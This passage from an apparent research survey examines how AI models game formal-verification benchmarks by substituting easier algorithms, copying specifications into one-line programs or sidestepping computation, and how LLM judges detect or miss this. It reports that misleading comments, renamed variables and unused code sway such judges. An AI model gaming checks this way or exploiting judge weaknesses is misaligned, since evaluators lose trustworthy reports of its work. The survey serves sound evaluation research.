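Whether a library call counts as algorithm substitution depends on whether the criterion requires the model to write the algorithm itself. Lean's standard library, for example, includes a merge sort with proofs about its behavior. If a task asks for merge sort and a model calls that function, the program runs merge sort, but the judge should still reject it under the ban on built-in routines.

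Zhao and colleagues don't report how many rejections fall into each category, so the drop in a score is not a substitution rate. The drop includes proof bypasses and false flags, and it omits substitutions that were missed. Gemini's 12 lost tasks in Dafny could therefore reflect more or fewer than 12 substitutions.

The paper also doesn't compare the judge's verdicts with human labels or name the model that acted as judge. Without worked examples, the three 2024 models that Neumüller's group tested missed 8% to 20% of real implementations. At those rates, a judge would wrongly flag three to nine of 43 faithful programs, which could explain most of Gemini's drop without any substitution. A newer judge might do much better, but nobody has shown that this one does.

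Still, the study is good evidence that models substitute simpler algorithms without being asked to. The models had a description of the algorithm and no instruction to look for shortcuts, and at least one submitted a simpler version anyway. A clear example such as the union-find program is enough to show this, even if the judge made many other mistakes. Estimating how often substitution happens would require reliable labels for both the rejected and the accepted programs.

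Splitting the published drops shouldn't take much work. A mechanical check for forbidden constructs, like the one Breen and colleagues use, could remove most of the proof bypasses before the judge runs. The judge's written analysis of each program presumably gives the reason for each rejection, so people could sort those reasons into categories and check a sample against the code.

All of these models date from 2025 or early 2026. Stronger models can prove harder algorithms correct, so they may substitute less often, but these results can't show whether they do.

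### Instructions and compliance checks in P³

Li and colleagues tried to prevent substitution as well as detect it. Their system, P³, has a language model plan a Lean program and its proof together before writing either. They tested it on AlgoVeri and on Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks. Neither benchmark sets explicit limits on running time, and agents could sometimes satisfy a specification with an impractical program, such as one that runs in exponential time.

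They therefore added an instruction to each task stating the expected strategy or asymptotic running time, and gave every system they compared the same instructions. The instructions provide a written criterion, although one that gives only a running time still leaves some choice of algorithm.

P³ first proposes several plans, each with a sketch of the program, a sketch of the proof, and the library functions and lemmas they will use. The agent discards any plan that violates the instruction, then chooses the remaining one that it predicts will be easiest to prove. Ease of proof still affects the choice of algorithm, but only among plans that appear to comply.

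The plan must pass a separate check before the agent edits the Lean file. The agent must then keep to the planned algorithm, or return to planning if it needs a different one. In their prompt, Li and colleagues describe switching algorithms during coding without saying so as the most common way that agents end up copying the specification or using an algorithm with the wrong running time. They don't say how often this happened.

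In Lean, someone who has proved that a suitable value exists can use the axiom of choice to refer to one without computing it, so a solution can have no algorithm at all. In their prompt, Li and colleagues also forbid this wherever the instruction requires a computation.

Once the proof is complete, a mechanical check looks for `sorry`, compiles the file and inspects its axioms. A compliance check then reads the program to judge whether it follows the instruction. If this check flags the program, the agent has to return to planning instead of replacing the code on the spot. A false flag at this stage wastes the agent's time and money but doesn't necessarily make it fail the task.

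According to the prompt, the compliance check covers only the marked section of the file that contains the main function. This keeps proof code from interfering with the check, but it could also hide the algorithm. In the Lean linear search that Zhao and colleagues print, the main function only calls a helper that does all the searching, and their template puts helpers in a different section. If the check covers nothing else, it would include the helper's name but not its code.

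### P³'s scores under the joint criterion

Li and colleagues count a task as solved only if Lean accepts the solution and the program follows the instruction. They compared P³ with a plain agent, which had Lean tools but no guidance on strategy, and a program-first agent, which wrote the program before attempting the proof. They also included Lean4Commit0, a benchmark that they built from 108 open-source libraries. In the table, each cell gives the percentage solved by the plain agent, the program-first agent and P³:

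| Model | Verina | AlgoVeri (Lean) | Lean4Commit0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0 / 67.7 / 77.2 | 36.4 / 33.8 / 44.2 | 11.1 / 13.0 / 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.3 / 60.8 / 72.0 | 33.8 / 31.2 / 39.0 | 9.3 / 11.1 / 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.0 / 61.9 / 73.0 | 35.1 / 32.5 / 40.3 | 10.2 / 13.0 / 17.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8 / 68.3 / 74.6 | 39.0 / 40.3 / 48.1 | 13.9 / 17.6 / 22.2 |

P³ solved the most tasks in every case. However, Li and colleagues don't report how many solutions Lean accepted before they applied the instructions, so any drop can't be compared with AlgoVeri's. They also don't say who or what judged compliance for the final scores.

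If the final judge was the compliance check built into P³, P³ had already revised its programs to satisfy that judge, while the other agents had not. Part of its advantage could then come from fitting its programs to what the judge accepts, including the judge's mistakes. An independent judge would remove this concern. On AlgoVeri, P³ leads the better of the other two agents by only four to six tasks out of 77, and each agent had one run per task, so a few wrong verdicts could noticeably change the gap.

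Li and colleagues describe one failure under the joint criterion. A Lean4Commit0 task asks for several functions, including ones that find the first and last occurrence of a byte in a sequence. The program-first agent used a search with no upper limit and failed what they call the final algorithmic evaluation.

They also break down P³'s 48 failures on Verina with Claude Opus 4.7: 26 were timeouts or tool failures, 15 were difficulties with the proof, 4 were inadequate plans and 3 were difficulties with the program. The breakdown has no separate category for breaking the instruction, so P³ probably seldom finished with a program that the final judge rejected. They don't break down the failures of the other agents, where substitution might have been more common.

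A deletion task shows how much the instruction's wording matters. A left-leaning red-black tree is a self-balancing search tree, so the usual deletion changes only nodes near one path from the root and takes time proportional to log n. The program-first agent tried to prove a deletion of this kind and reached 6,344 lines without finishing. P³ chose to rebuild the tree instead and finished in 1,105 lines, which Li and colleagues present as a success for planning.

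Deleting a value by rebuilding the tree may also be algorithm substitution. Rebuilding appears to mean listing the remaining values and making a new tree from them, which takes at least one step per value. In a tree with a million values, the usual deletion follows a path of at most about 40 nodes. The paper doesn't quote the instruction for this task. If the instruction required the usual method or logarithmic time, the final judge missed a substitution in one of the paper's main examples. If it required only a balanced tree without the deleted value, the solution is faithful.

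### One-line programs in WybeCoder

A specification can also contain an algorithm for the model to copy. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) found this often in Verina. One task asks how many numbers in an array are below a threshold, and its postcondition includes a function that goes through the array and counts them. A model can call the same function in its program, which leaves almost nothing to prove.

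A program that copies its specification can be correct but very slow. Zhao and colleagues show a Lean specification from VeriCoding, another benchmark, that defines the length of the longest increasing subsequence by listing every subsequence. A list of 30 numbers has more than a billion subsequences, so a program that copied this computation would be useful only for short lists.

WybeCoder's agents write imperative programs, which use loops and variables that change, and prove them correct in Lean. Because these programs can call any ordinary Lean function, an agent can put an entire solution in one `return` statement even when the specification gives no hints. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore wrote rules that allow only constant-time built-in operations in the parts of a program that determine its running time, but let code used only in the proof call anything. They put the rules in the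 agents' prompts and had a language model judge whether each program followed them.

With GPT-5, the solve rate on Verina fell from 75.1% (142 of 189 tasks) to 51.9% (98 tasks) after Gloeckle and colleagues guarded against these shortcuts. They reviewed the remaining programs by hand and found them properly imperative. This is better evidence than AlgoVeri provides, because people looked at what the judge accepted. But the researchers don't say how many programs they reviewed or whether they checked for programs that were wrongly rejected.

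This drop also measures something different from AlgoVeri's. In AlgoVeri, the judge filtered solutions that models had already submitted. Gloeckle and colleagues appear to have rerun GPT-5 under the new rules, so the 44-task difference probably includes some tasks where the model tried to write a loop but couldn't prove it correct. The difference is therefore a better measure of how much the shortcuts helped than of how many programs used them.

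*WybeCoder* also gives credit on Verina for proving that no program can meet a specification. Its project site lists 140 solved tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, of which 12 are proofs of this kind. A substitution rate should leave out these 12 tasks because they have no program to check.

The judge checks a program's form but not which algorithm it uses, so a bubble sort written with loops would pass even if the task asked for merge sort. Gloeckle and colleagues found a milder case when they read the solutions. One description required moving elements within an array, but an agent instead used a library function that appends elements, because this made the proof easier.

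The sorting experiments show why a model might substitute an easier algorithm for the one requested. When asked for particular algorithms, models often verified insertion sort, selection sort, bubble sort and binary insertion sort, which all take quadratic time in the worst case. They failed on heapsort, in-place quicksort and a merge sort with loops. A model asked for a verified heapsort therefore has several easier ways to satisfy the same sorting specification.

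The researchers then divided each of the three harder algorithms into three procedures and wrote a specification for each procedure. Claude Opus 4.5 verified all of heapsort, using 357 subagents, but left one procedure unproved in each of quicksort and merge sort. Separate specifications also narrow the choice of algorithm. If one procedure must turn an array into a heap, for example, an insertion sort alone no longer meets the requirements. Each specification still constrains only what its procedure computes, so someone has to check that the main program uses the procedures.

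Gloeckle and colleagues are also cautious about other published results. Harmonic, a company that develops AI for mathematics, reported 96.8% on Verina in 2025. Gloeckle and colleagues argue that it is unclear how much of this score reflects real progress in writing programs, because they couldn't examine the solutions or rule out copying from the specifications.

### Audits that stop at the specification

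In *CLEVER*, a set of 161 Lean problems, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) try to prevent copying by avoiding specifications that reveal an implementation or that a trivial program can satisfy. A model has to write a specification that matches a hidden one, then write a program and prove that it meets the specification. None of these steps checks which algorithm the program uses.

Hiding the implementation doesn't always work either. CLEVER describes the Fibonacci numbers as a relation that a program can't run directly, but Gloeckle and colleagues point out that a model can easily recover the usual recursive definition from it. That definition takes exponential time if the program doesn't store earlier results.

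*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, examines whether verified programs have meaningful specifications. It reproduced an earlier system that writes Dafny programs and translates them to Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the outputs, but 94.7% of the accepted outputs had no postcondition. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. The rest had postconditions written directly in the program file, some of which could still be meaningful.

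Without a postcondition, a Dafny method can return any value of the right type. Auditing such methods for fidelity would be premature, because nobody has proved that they compute the right answer. AlgoVeri avoids this form of the problem because experts write the specifications and models can't change them.

Vempaty and colleagues recommend that researchers report more than the share of programs the verifier accepts. They suggest checking whether the proof refers to a specification and whether that specification captures what the user wanted. For the second check, researchers can, for example, turn the postcondition into a program and test whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Neither check would detect a linear scan submitted as binary search.

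Many benchmarks don't specify an algorithm, so an auditor has no criterion for identifying substitution. For ordinary, test-based benchmarks, *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) uses a judge to predict the expected technique from the problem statement and separately label the technique in the code, then counts how often the two match. The same method would work on verified programs, but a mismatch would be weak evidence of substitution. If the statement asks only for a sorted list, heapsort is a valid solution even if the judge expected merge sort.

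## Experiments that rewrite code to test the detectors

The models in these benchmarks probably substituted other algorithms because they were easier to prove, not to fool an audit. That could change once audits affect scores, because training might then reward programs that only look faithful. Researchers can test a detector's robustness by rewriting programs and checking whether its output changes. Nearly all of these experiments come from research on plagiarism, where the rewriting has a different aim.

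### Two aims of rewriting

A plagiarist wants a copied program to look different from its source, but someone substituting an algorithm has the opposite goal of making a different program look like the intended one.

| | Plagiarism | Algorithm substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | Copy of someone's solution | Solution that uses an easier algorithm |
| Desired appearance | Unlike the source | Like the intended algorithm |
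| A similarity tool fails if its score is | Too low | Too high |
| Corresponding error in a fidelity audit | False flag | Missed substitution |

The last row assumes that a rewritten copy still uses its source's algorithm, as it usually does. If an auditor used the source as the reference, a low score would lead them to reject a faithful program. Plagiarism experiments therefore provide evidence about false flags caused by differences in style, but very little about missed substitutions.

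The exception is a rewrite that changes the algorithm. A plagiarism detector should still match the rewritten code to its source, but an audit should not. In *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*, Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues (2025) classify replacing one sorting algorithm with another as partial re-implementation, which they rank among the most effective ways to disguise copied code. They acknowledge that copies become hard to tell from independent work once enough of the code is new.

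### Ignoring unused statements and statement order

Because JPlag ignores short matches, small changes scattered through a copy can sharply lower the copy's similarity score. Automated tools can use this weakness to make a copy score no higher than unrelated work.

*Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization* (Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues, 2024) adds a step before the comparison to undo some of these changes. JPlag records which variables each statement reads and writes. It also marks a statement as critical if it affects the program's behavior other than by setting a variable, as print statements and loops do.

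JPlag then builds a graph with arrows from each statement that sets a variable to the statements that may use its value. It removes every statement that has no path to a critical one. It puts the rest in a standard order that respects their dependencies, so swapping two independent statements makes no difference.

In the paper's example, a program prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. A variant declares a variable it never uses and increases its counter before printing instead of afterward. JPlag removes the unused declaration and restores the order of the other two statements, which raises the similarity to 100%. An instructor who investigates the match still sees the original code.

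Sağlam and colleagues tested normalization on 1,115 student programs and 285 disguised copies. Inserting statements lowered the average similarity between copies and their sources to less than 25% in all four sets of programs, and normalization raised it to more than 96%. Copies disguised only by reordering averaged at least 90% even without normalization. Normalization hardly changed the scores of unrelated programs.

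This defense suits a fidelity audit fairly well because removing unused statements and standardizing the order of independent ones doesn't change how a program computes its answer.

### Merging matches across gaps

Subsequence merging works on the matches instead of the programs. JPlag looks for pairs of matches that are next to each other, in the same order, in both programs. By default, it joins a pair if each match has at least two tokens and the gap between them is at most six tokens. It deletes the unmatched tokens in the gap, repeats the process until it can't join any more matches, and then discards those that are still too short.

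The example in the merging paper has three matches, all shorter than the minimum length of four, so the similarity starts at 0%. Joining two of the matches raises the similarity to 59%, and joining the third raises it to 100%. The method doesn't depend on how someone altered the code, which is useful when an instructor doesn't know what kind of disguise to expect.

Deleting tokens is much riskier in an audit, because those tokens may be what distinguishes two algorithms. The linear scan and the binary search for the sorted-array task share two runs of JPlag's tokens: *assign, while, assign* and *end-while, return*. In the binary search, the five tokens *if, assign, else, assign, end-if* separate these runs and represent the branch that discards part of the range.

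With a minimum match length of four, the two programs score 0 without merging. JPlag's default merging rule deletes the whole branch and joins the two runs into a match of five tokens, which raises the score to 2 × 5 / (5 + 6), or 0.91. Merging would therefore make a linear scan look almost identical to a binary search.

### Results for code rewritten by a language model

*Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* tests both defenses, separately and together, on six sets of student programs. The researchers inserted statements and applied automatic refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behavior. They also had GPT-4 rewrite programs using 15 prompts, which ranged from requests for small structural changes to requests for a new implementation.

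Each cell in the table's middle three columns gives the median similarity between copies and their sources with no defense, with normalization, with merging and with both. The last column gives the median for independently written programs, with no defense and with both defenses. All figures are percentages.

| Programs | Inserted statements | Refactoring | GPT-4 rewriting | Independent programs |
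|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network (Java) | 11 / 100 / 35 / 100 | 19 / 19 / 42 / 36 | 55 / 55 / 74 / 75 | 5 → 7 |
| Spanning tree (Java) | 20 / 100 / 58 / 100 | 18 / 15 / 43 / 41 | 67 / 69 / 84 / 83 | 0 → 7 |
| Tic-tac-toe (Java) | 5 / 100 / 22 / 100 | 14 / 13 / 25 / 25 | 28 / 28 / 39 / 38 | 6 → 8 |
| Board game (Java) | 19 / 97 / 25 / 97 | 35 / 34 / 41 / 40 | Not tested | 16 → 17 |
| Homework 1 (C++) | 19 / 43 / 39 / 74 | Not tested | 20 / 15 / 23 / 19 | 10 → 12 |
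| Homework 5 (C++) | 19 / 39 / 41 / 75 | Not tested | 41 / 36 / 51 / 49 | 12 → 13 |

Normalization almost completely reverses the effect of inserted statements in Java, but has little effect on refactored code or code that GPT-4 rewrote. Merging raises the median for GPT-4's rewrites by 3 to 19 points. GPT-4 is an old model, and current models can probably rewrite a program more thoroughly.

An auditor wouldn't necessarily consider a low score after GPT-4's rewriting a mistake, because asking GPT-4 for a new implementation could have changed the algorithm. The researchers did not label which algorithm each rewritten program used. GPT-4 also sometimes changed what a program did, which a verifier would normally catch in an audit.

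The spanning-tree programs show most clearly why JPlag, even with these defenses, doesn't check which algorithm a program uses. The assignment required Prim's algorithm, but the median similarity between independent solutions was 0% without the defenses and only 7% with both. The designers deliberately kept these scores low, so a single student's solution would be a poor reference for an audit, as with the k-means programs.

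Programs from the same model also resemble each other. The researchers had GPT-4 write 50 solutions from the task description for each of three assignments. Without defenses, the median similarity between them was 20% to 33%, compared with 0% to 6% for the students' programs. This could bias an audit that compares submissions with a library of programs for each algorithm. If people wrote the intended solutions and a model wrote the rival solutions, the model's faithful submissions might score closer to the rival solutions because of their style. Both libraries should therefore include programs from the same range of authors.

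A newer defense rewrites each program into a standard form before JPlag reads it. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) represents each program as a graph that combines its syntax tree, order of evaluation and dependences. The method then applies 14 kinds of transformation, such as turning every *for* loop into a *while* loop and moving a value used only once to the place where it is used. It also removes unused statements. The defense significantly improved detection of copies disguised by insertion or refactoring, but the researchers say no current approach deals adequately with rewriting by AI.

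This suits an audit better than merging does, because each transformation must preserve the program's behavior and none simply deletes a difference. But the transformations are designed for Java, so Dafny, Verus and Lean would need their own. *Towards Robust Plagiarism Detection in Programming Education* (Maisch, Hagel and Bartel, 2025) takes a less ambitious approach and lets JPlag match tokens more tolerantly. This widened the median gap between copies and original work by only 1 to 6 points.

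### Removing the names

An algorithm-recognition experiment in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* comes closer to testing for missed substitutions. The researchers replaced the identifiers in Java methods with random names and repeated the plain scoring question. They kept each model's original score threshold, so the names were the only intended change.

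| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.77 |

F1 rose for all three models. The researchers suggest that misleading names caused false matches, such as when a method called `sort` doesn't implement bubble sort. The models could still recognize most of the real implementations without the names.

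The paper's text reports that removing names lowered recall by 4 to 5 points for every model, but its table shows Llama's recall rising from 0.80 to 0.84. The discrepancy matters for an audit because Llama's false flags fell from 20% to 16% of faithful programs if the table is right, but rose if the text is right.

The gain in precision is easier to interpret. If the averages came from one algorithm, then with the original names Mixtral would accept about 90 of 100 real implementations and 63 other methods. With random names, it would accept 85 real implementations and 27 other methods. Averages over seven algorithms can't be combined this exactly, but the reduction in false matches is clearly large.

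Misleading names could be even more common in an audit. If a task supplies a function called `binary_search`, every submission has that name, even if it uses a linear scan. But most of the other methods in the experiment were again unrelated code, so the results don't show how much renaming would help a judge distinguish two algorithms for the same task.

### How comments, names and unused code sway a judge

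*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) measured how superficial changes to code affect language models' judgments of whether it is correct. The test set has 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. Moon and colleagues removed the existing comments, made one kind of superficial change at a time, and compared six models' verdicts before and after.

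The table gives the results for two of the judges on Python programs. Each cell shows the percentage of correct programs that the judge accepted, followed by the percentage of incorrect programs that it accepted.

| Change | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 36.9 | 64.2 / 19.3 |
| Comment claims the code is correct | 92.2 / 49.0 | 82.8 / 34.7 |
| Comment says the author is an expert | 84.6 / 39.2 | 63.2 / 18.7 |
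| Comment says the author is a beginner | 79.6 / 29.0 | 53.2 / 13.2 |
| Comments describe the wrong task | 60.5 / 17.5 | 48.7 / 14.5 |
| Random variable names | 87.3 / 44.6 | 73.0 / 31.0 |
| One unused function | 77.7 / 32.8 | 60.7 / 19.8 |

Comments that described the wrong task had the largest effect on GPT-4o, whose acceptance rate for correct programs fell by 24 percentage points. Across all judges and languages, the average change in accuracy, up or down, was 15.3 points for these comments, 4.3 for random names and 3.1 for one unused function. Larger models weren't reliably better, since comments about the wrong task affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o mini.

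These judges were assessing correctness, which in an audit a verifier has already settled. The effect on algorithm recognition could be larger or smaller. A comment that names the intended algorithm bears directly on which algorithm the code uses, so it might influence a judge more than a general claim that the code is correct. All six judges are older models, and newer ones may read the code more carefully.

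Random names made these judges more likely to accept incorrect programs but reduced false matches in the algorithm-recognition test. The judges answered different questions in the two tests, and the replacement names may have differed too. Moon and colleagues used 24-letter names in their main test. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-character names lowered acceptance below its original level, names of two or more characters raised it above that level, and longer names raised it further. An auditor who replaces names should therefore use one naming scheme for every program and measure the judge's error rates under that scheme.

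Larger amounts of unused code had a clearer effect. Adding eight unused functions to each Python program raised Gemini's acceptance rate from 80% to 89% for correct programs and from 37% to 53% for incorrect ones. Verified submissions can contain long proofs that have no effect on the algorithm. It is not known whether proof code also makes judges more lenient, but the possibility is a good reason to remove proofs before judging.

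Moon and colleagues tried to reduce these effects by asking Gemini to write test cases before judging the code. The average change in accuracy fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 for incorrect ones. Overall accuracy on the unaltered code also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Test cases that check only outputs would be even less useful in an audit.

The wording around the code can matter as much as the code's appearance. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) keeps the programs the same and changes only cues in the judge's prompt, such as the order of the two candidates or remarks that favor one of them. A GPT-based judge chose the better set of tests 77.5% of the time under the normal prompt and 62.5% with distracting material added. Some cues improved accuracy when they favored the right answer and reduced it when they favored the wrong one.

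Their recommendation to report sensitivity to the prompt applies to fidelity audits. For example, running AlgoVeri's programs through a neutral version of its prompt would show how many rejections depend on the warning about tricks. An auditor who asks a judge to compare a submission with a reference should also run the comparison in both orders and have a person review any pair that gets different verdicts.

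### Preparing a submission for an audit

An auditor can remove many of these cues before using a tool or a judge. The simplest way is to delete comments and proof annotations, replace the programmer's names with neutral ones and apply a standard layout. The auditor needs to keep the names of library functions, because if a call to Python's `sorted` were renamed, the judge could no longer tell that the code used a library function to sort.

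Of these measures, only renaming has been tested directly on algorithm recognition, and that test used three models from 2024. Deleting comments prevents them from influencing the judge, but it can also remove a truthful explanation that would help the judge recognize an unusual legitimate variant. The auditor should measure the effect on false flags as well as on missed substitutions.

The next step is to remove code that can't affect the result. JPlag's normalization has tested well for similarity scores, but nobody in these studies tested it as preparation for a language-model judge. It also leaves too much code in place for this purpose. Suppose a program runs a binary search, ignores its answer and returns the result of a linear scan. JPlag would keep the binary search because it treats loops as critical. If the verifier has proved that the loop ends, an auditor can safely remove the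 loop when it changes nothing that the rest of the program uses.

A stricter check works backward from the returned value. The auditor keeps the statements that set this value, the conditions that control whether those statements run, and everything they depend on. Programmers call the result a backward slice. In the example, the slice contains the scan but not the binary search, so the judge receives only the code that could have produced the answer.

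However, the auditor's definition of "result" must also include changes to data that later calls can use. In union-find, `find` can locate the root with one loop and compress the path with another. The returned root doesn't depend on the second loop, so a slice from the returned value would delete path compression from a faithful program.

A slice includes any code that might affect the result, so it can also keep code that never does. Slicing can't expose the binary search that uses `mid := low`, because the loop that looks like a binary search does produce the answer. Neutral names remove one misleading cue, but the auditor still needs to inspect how the range shrinks or record which positions the program reads.

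None of these studies tests the backward check, or the full combination of steps, in a fidelity audit. A suitable experiment would run a judge on a labeled validation set before and after preparation and report both error rates. F1 alone could hide a trade-off like GPT-4o mini's in the renaming test, where its F1 rose even though it missed more real implementations.

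## Evidence on legitimate variants that are wrongly flagged

A fidelity audit is most likely to flag a faithful program when the program has a form the auditor didn't expect. Several such forms are common enough in textbooks and verified code that an auditor can prepare for them.

### Forms that faithful programs take

The same algorithm can use recursion or a loop, and there is often more than one way to write the loop. *Quicksort Revisited*, by Certezeanu, Drossopoulou and colleagues, verifies a recursive quicksort in Dafny and then develops a version with a loop. The standard loop version keeps a stack of the ranges left to sort, but this one keeps a stack of pivot positions. An audit with only the recursive version as a reference could easily flag both loop versions.

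Legitimate variants can also differ in data layout. One of O'Neill's genuine sieves stores the upcoming multiples of each prime in a priority queue, a structure that gives quick access to its smallest entry, instead of crossing off numbers in a table. A pattern that requires an array of crossed-off numbers would reject this program.

A hybrid algorithm contains a second complete algorithm. Sedgewick and Wayne recommend in their *Algorithms* lecture slides that quicksort switch to insertion sort for subarrays of about 10 items or fewer, because quicksort has too much overhead on tiny arrays. On a seven-number input like the one in PyBryt's example, such a program would run only insertion sort. An auditor who records intermediate values therefore needs inputs much longer than any plausible cutoff.

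An algorithm's most distinctive step can be in a helper function. Tony Hoare published quicksort as Algorithm 64 and its partition step separately, as Algorithm 63. Filliâtre's verified version, *Algorithm 64 (quicksort)*, keeps the two separate and gives only a specification for partition. An auditor who read only the main procedure would find two recursive calls and no partitioning code. If a model submitted such a file to AlgoVeri, the judge should reject it for not implementing partition, but not for using the wrong algorithm.

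### A maximum reshaped for its proof

Verified programs also vary because some forms are easier to prove correct. Li and colleagues compare two ways of finding the largest number in a nonempty list. One uses structural recursion, which handles the first element and calls itself on the rest. The other uses a fold, which goes through the list and updates a running value. In simplified form:

```
structural recursion                 fold

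max_of([a])      = a                 best := first element of list
max_of(a : rest) =                   for each x in list:
    larger of a and max_of(rest)         best := larger of best and x
                                     return best
```

The specification requires the result to be in the list and no element to be larger than it. The proof for the recursive version follows the structure of the code. If the result for `rest` has both properties, then the larger of that result and `a` has them for the whole list.

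The fold needs a more general lemma, because `best` may no longer be the first element after a few steps: for *any* starting value, the result is either that value or an element of the list, and is at least as large as the starting value and every element. The specification doesn't mention arbitrary starting values, so a model has to come up with this lemma itself.

Li and colleagues call the fold arguably more idiomatic, but their planner chooses the recursion because its proof is simpler. An auditor who collects references from ordinary, unverified code may therefore get folds and loops, while the verified submissions are mostly recursive. The key values would also differ. On the list 3, 8, 5, the recursion produces 5, 8 and 8, while `best` takes the values 3, 3, 8 and 8.

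Both programs examine every element and keep the larger of two values at each step, so both should pass nearly any criterion for this task. A memory limit could be an exception, since the recursion may need a pending call for each element. An easy proof alone is not evidence of substitution.

### Whether quicksort on lists is quicksort

Introductions to functional programming often present this program as quicksort:

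```
quicksort([])       = []
quicksort(p : rest) = quicksort(elements of rest below p)
                      ++ [p] ++
                      quicksort(elements of rest not below p)
```

Here `++` joins two lists. The program never changes a list, so it partitions by building two new ones. The usual version swaps elements within a single array.

The main argument for accepting the list version is that it follows quicksort's strategy of choosing a pivot, dividing the other elements around it and sorting each part. The blog post *About Haskell and why the quicksort example is bogus* (2005) concludes that a Haskell version and a C version do almost exactly the same thing, although the Haskell version may waste a great deal of memory. The number of comparisons also grows at the same rate. Sedgewick and Wayne give an average of about 1.39·n·log₂ n for quicksort on distinct elements, and the list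 version makes about twice as many on a randomly ordered list because it goes through `rest` twice.

The argument against the list version is that sorting in place is much of the reason to use quicksort. Sedgewick's *Implementing Quicksort Programs* describes quicksort as needing negligible extra storage. Sedgewick and Wayne state that it is in-place, with a constant amount of extra memory for partitioning and about log n for the pending calls. With a million elements, the list version copies 999,999 of them in its first partition.

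Sighingnow's blog post *quicksort in haskell* says that the list version is not genuine quicksort, citing O'Neill's paper on the sieve. O'Neill rejected the two-line sieve because it performed different operations, and far more of them, but accepted sieves that replaced the array with other data structures. By that standard, the list version of quicksort looks more like the sieves O'Neill accepted.

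Sedgewick and Wayne's slides give some support to both sides on whether quicksort must partition in place. They list in-place partitioning as an implementation detail and remark that an extra array would make partitioning easier but isn't worthwhile. This treats a version with an extra array as a poor quicksort rather than a different algorithm.

The disagreement mostly disappears once the task fixes a level:

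| What the task requires | List version |
|---|---|
| A sorted list | Accept |
| Quicksort, meaning any sort that partitions around a pivot and sorts the parts | Accept |
| Quicksort with a random pivot | Reject, because it always uses the first element |
| In-place quicksort | Reject, because it builds new lists |

Rosetta Code's *Sorting algorithms/Quicksort* task is to sort "an array (or list)", which permits a list version. *WybeCoder* asked for in-place quicksort, which the models failed to verify. A list version would have been a substitution there because it avoids the part that made the task hard.

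The supplied function signature can conflict with the description. If the description asks for in-place partitioning but the function must take an immutable list and return another, a program can comply only by first copying the list into an array. A benchmark that translates one description into several languages should check for this conflict, or it may flag every natural solution in one of those languages.

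### How much correct solutions vary

Luxton-Reilly, Denny and colleagues (2013), in *On the Differences Between Correct Student Solutions*, measured how often beginners write the same control flow. Students in an introductory course solved ten short Java exercises, and a tool grouped the correct solutions by control-flow graph. The 1,622 solutions had 278 different graphs, 166 of which occurred only once. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for five of the exercises:

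| Exercise | Correct solutions | Different graphs | Share with the most common graph | Share with one of the five most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 132 | 6 | 77% | 99% |
| `countOdds` | 140 | 17 | 70% | 89% |
| `posOfValInArray` | 135 | 34 | 42% | 67% |
| `sumValues` | 133 | 56 | 20% | 53% |
| `weeklyPay` | 179 | 58 | 10% | 35% |

The instructor's solution was sometimes a poor reference. For `weeklyPay`, which calculates wages with a bonus that depends on age, only 5 of the 179 students' solutions had the same graph as the instructor's. The instructor limited the bonus with calls to minimum and maximum functions, so the code had no branches, while one student wrote a separate branch for each age range. An audit that required the instructor's graph would have flagged 97% of these correct solutions, and 137 of 138 for `magicNumbers`.

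These exercises didn't prescribe an algorithm, so some of the variation may reflect different methods. In `reverse`, 101 students filled a new array and 17 used a structure that swapped elements in place, which is the same difference as in the quicksort dispute. Still, most of the extra graphs for an exercise like `weeklyPay` probably come from how students arranged their conditions.

The forms that occur only once can also be used to estimate how often an auditor will see a new form. A standard estimate of the chance that the next solution has an unseen form is the number of forms seen once divided by the number of solutions. For `magicNumbers`, that is 29/138, or 21%. Even with all 138 solutions as references, requiring an exact match on control flow would reject about a fifth of new correct solutions.

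### Honest programs that look alike

Short tasks can also make independent programs look copied. *Choosing Code Segments to Exclude from Code Similarity Detection* (Simon, Karnalim and colleagues, 2020) examined assignments from 29 programming courses and found several innocent reasons for matching code. The language may require certain lines, there may be one obvious way to do a step, or a teacher may have suggested an approach. Some courses also let students copy from outside sources.

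Some tasks are "bottlenecked", meaning that their requirements leave little room for variation. Naming an algorithm can have this effect. When one assignment asked for a divide-and-conquer solution, most students wrote the same number of recursive calls, the same stopping condition and a similar merging step. An algorithm audit checks for these features, but they don't show whether one student copied another.

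UC Irvine's *Detecting Plagiarism in ICS*, a guide for instructors, advises that assignments with solutions shorter than about two pages usually aren't worth checking with similarity tools. Many textbook algorithms are much shorter than that. In Dickey's experience with contest-style problems, independently written answers resembled each other mainly when they were very short.

*Similarity and originality in code* (Mann and Frew, 2006) examines the boundary between plagiarism and normal variation in student assignments. According to Joy, Sinclair and colleagues (2012), the students in that study regarded 60% to 90% similarity as normal. This range reflects what students considered acceptable, not how similar independent programs were. The independent k-means programs in JPlag's evaluation never exceeded 27% similarity, so the normal level evidently depends on the task and the measure.

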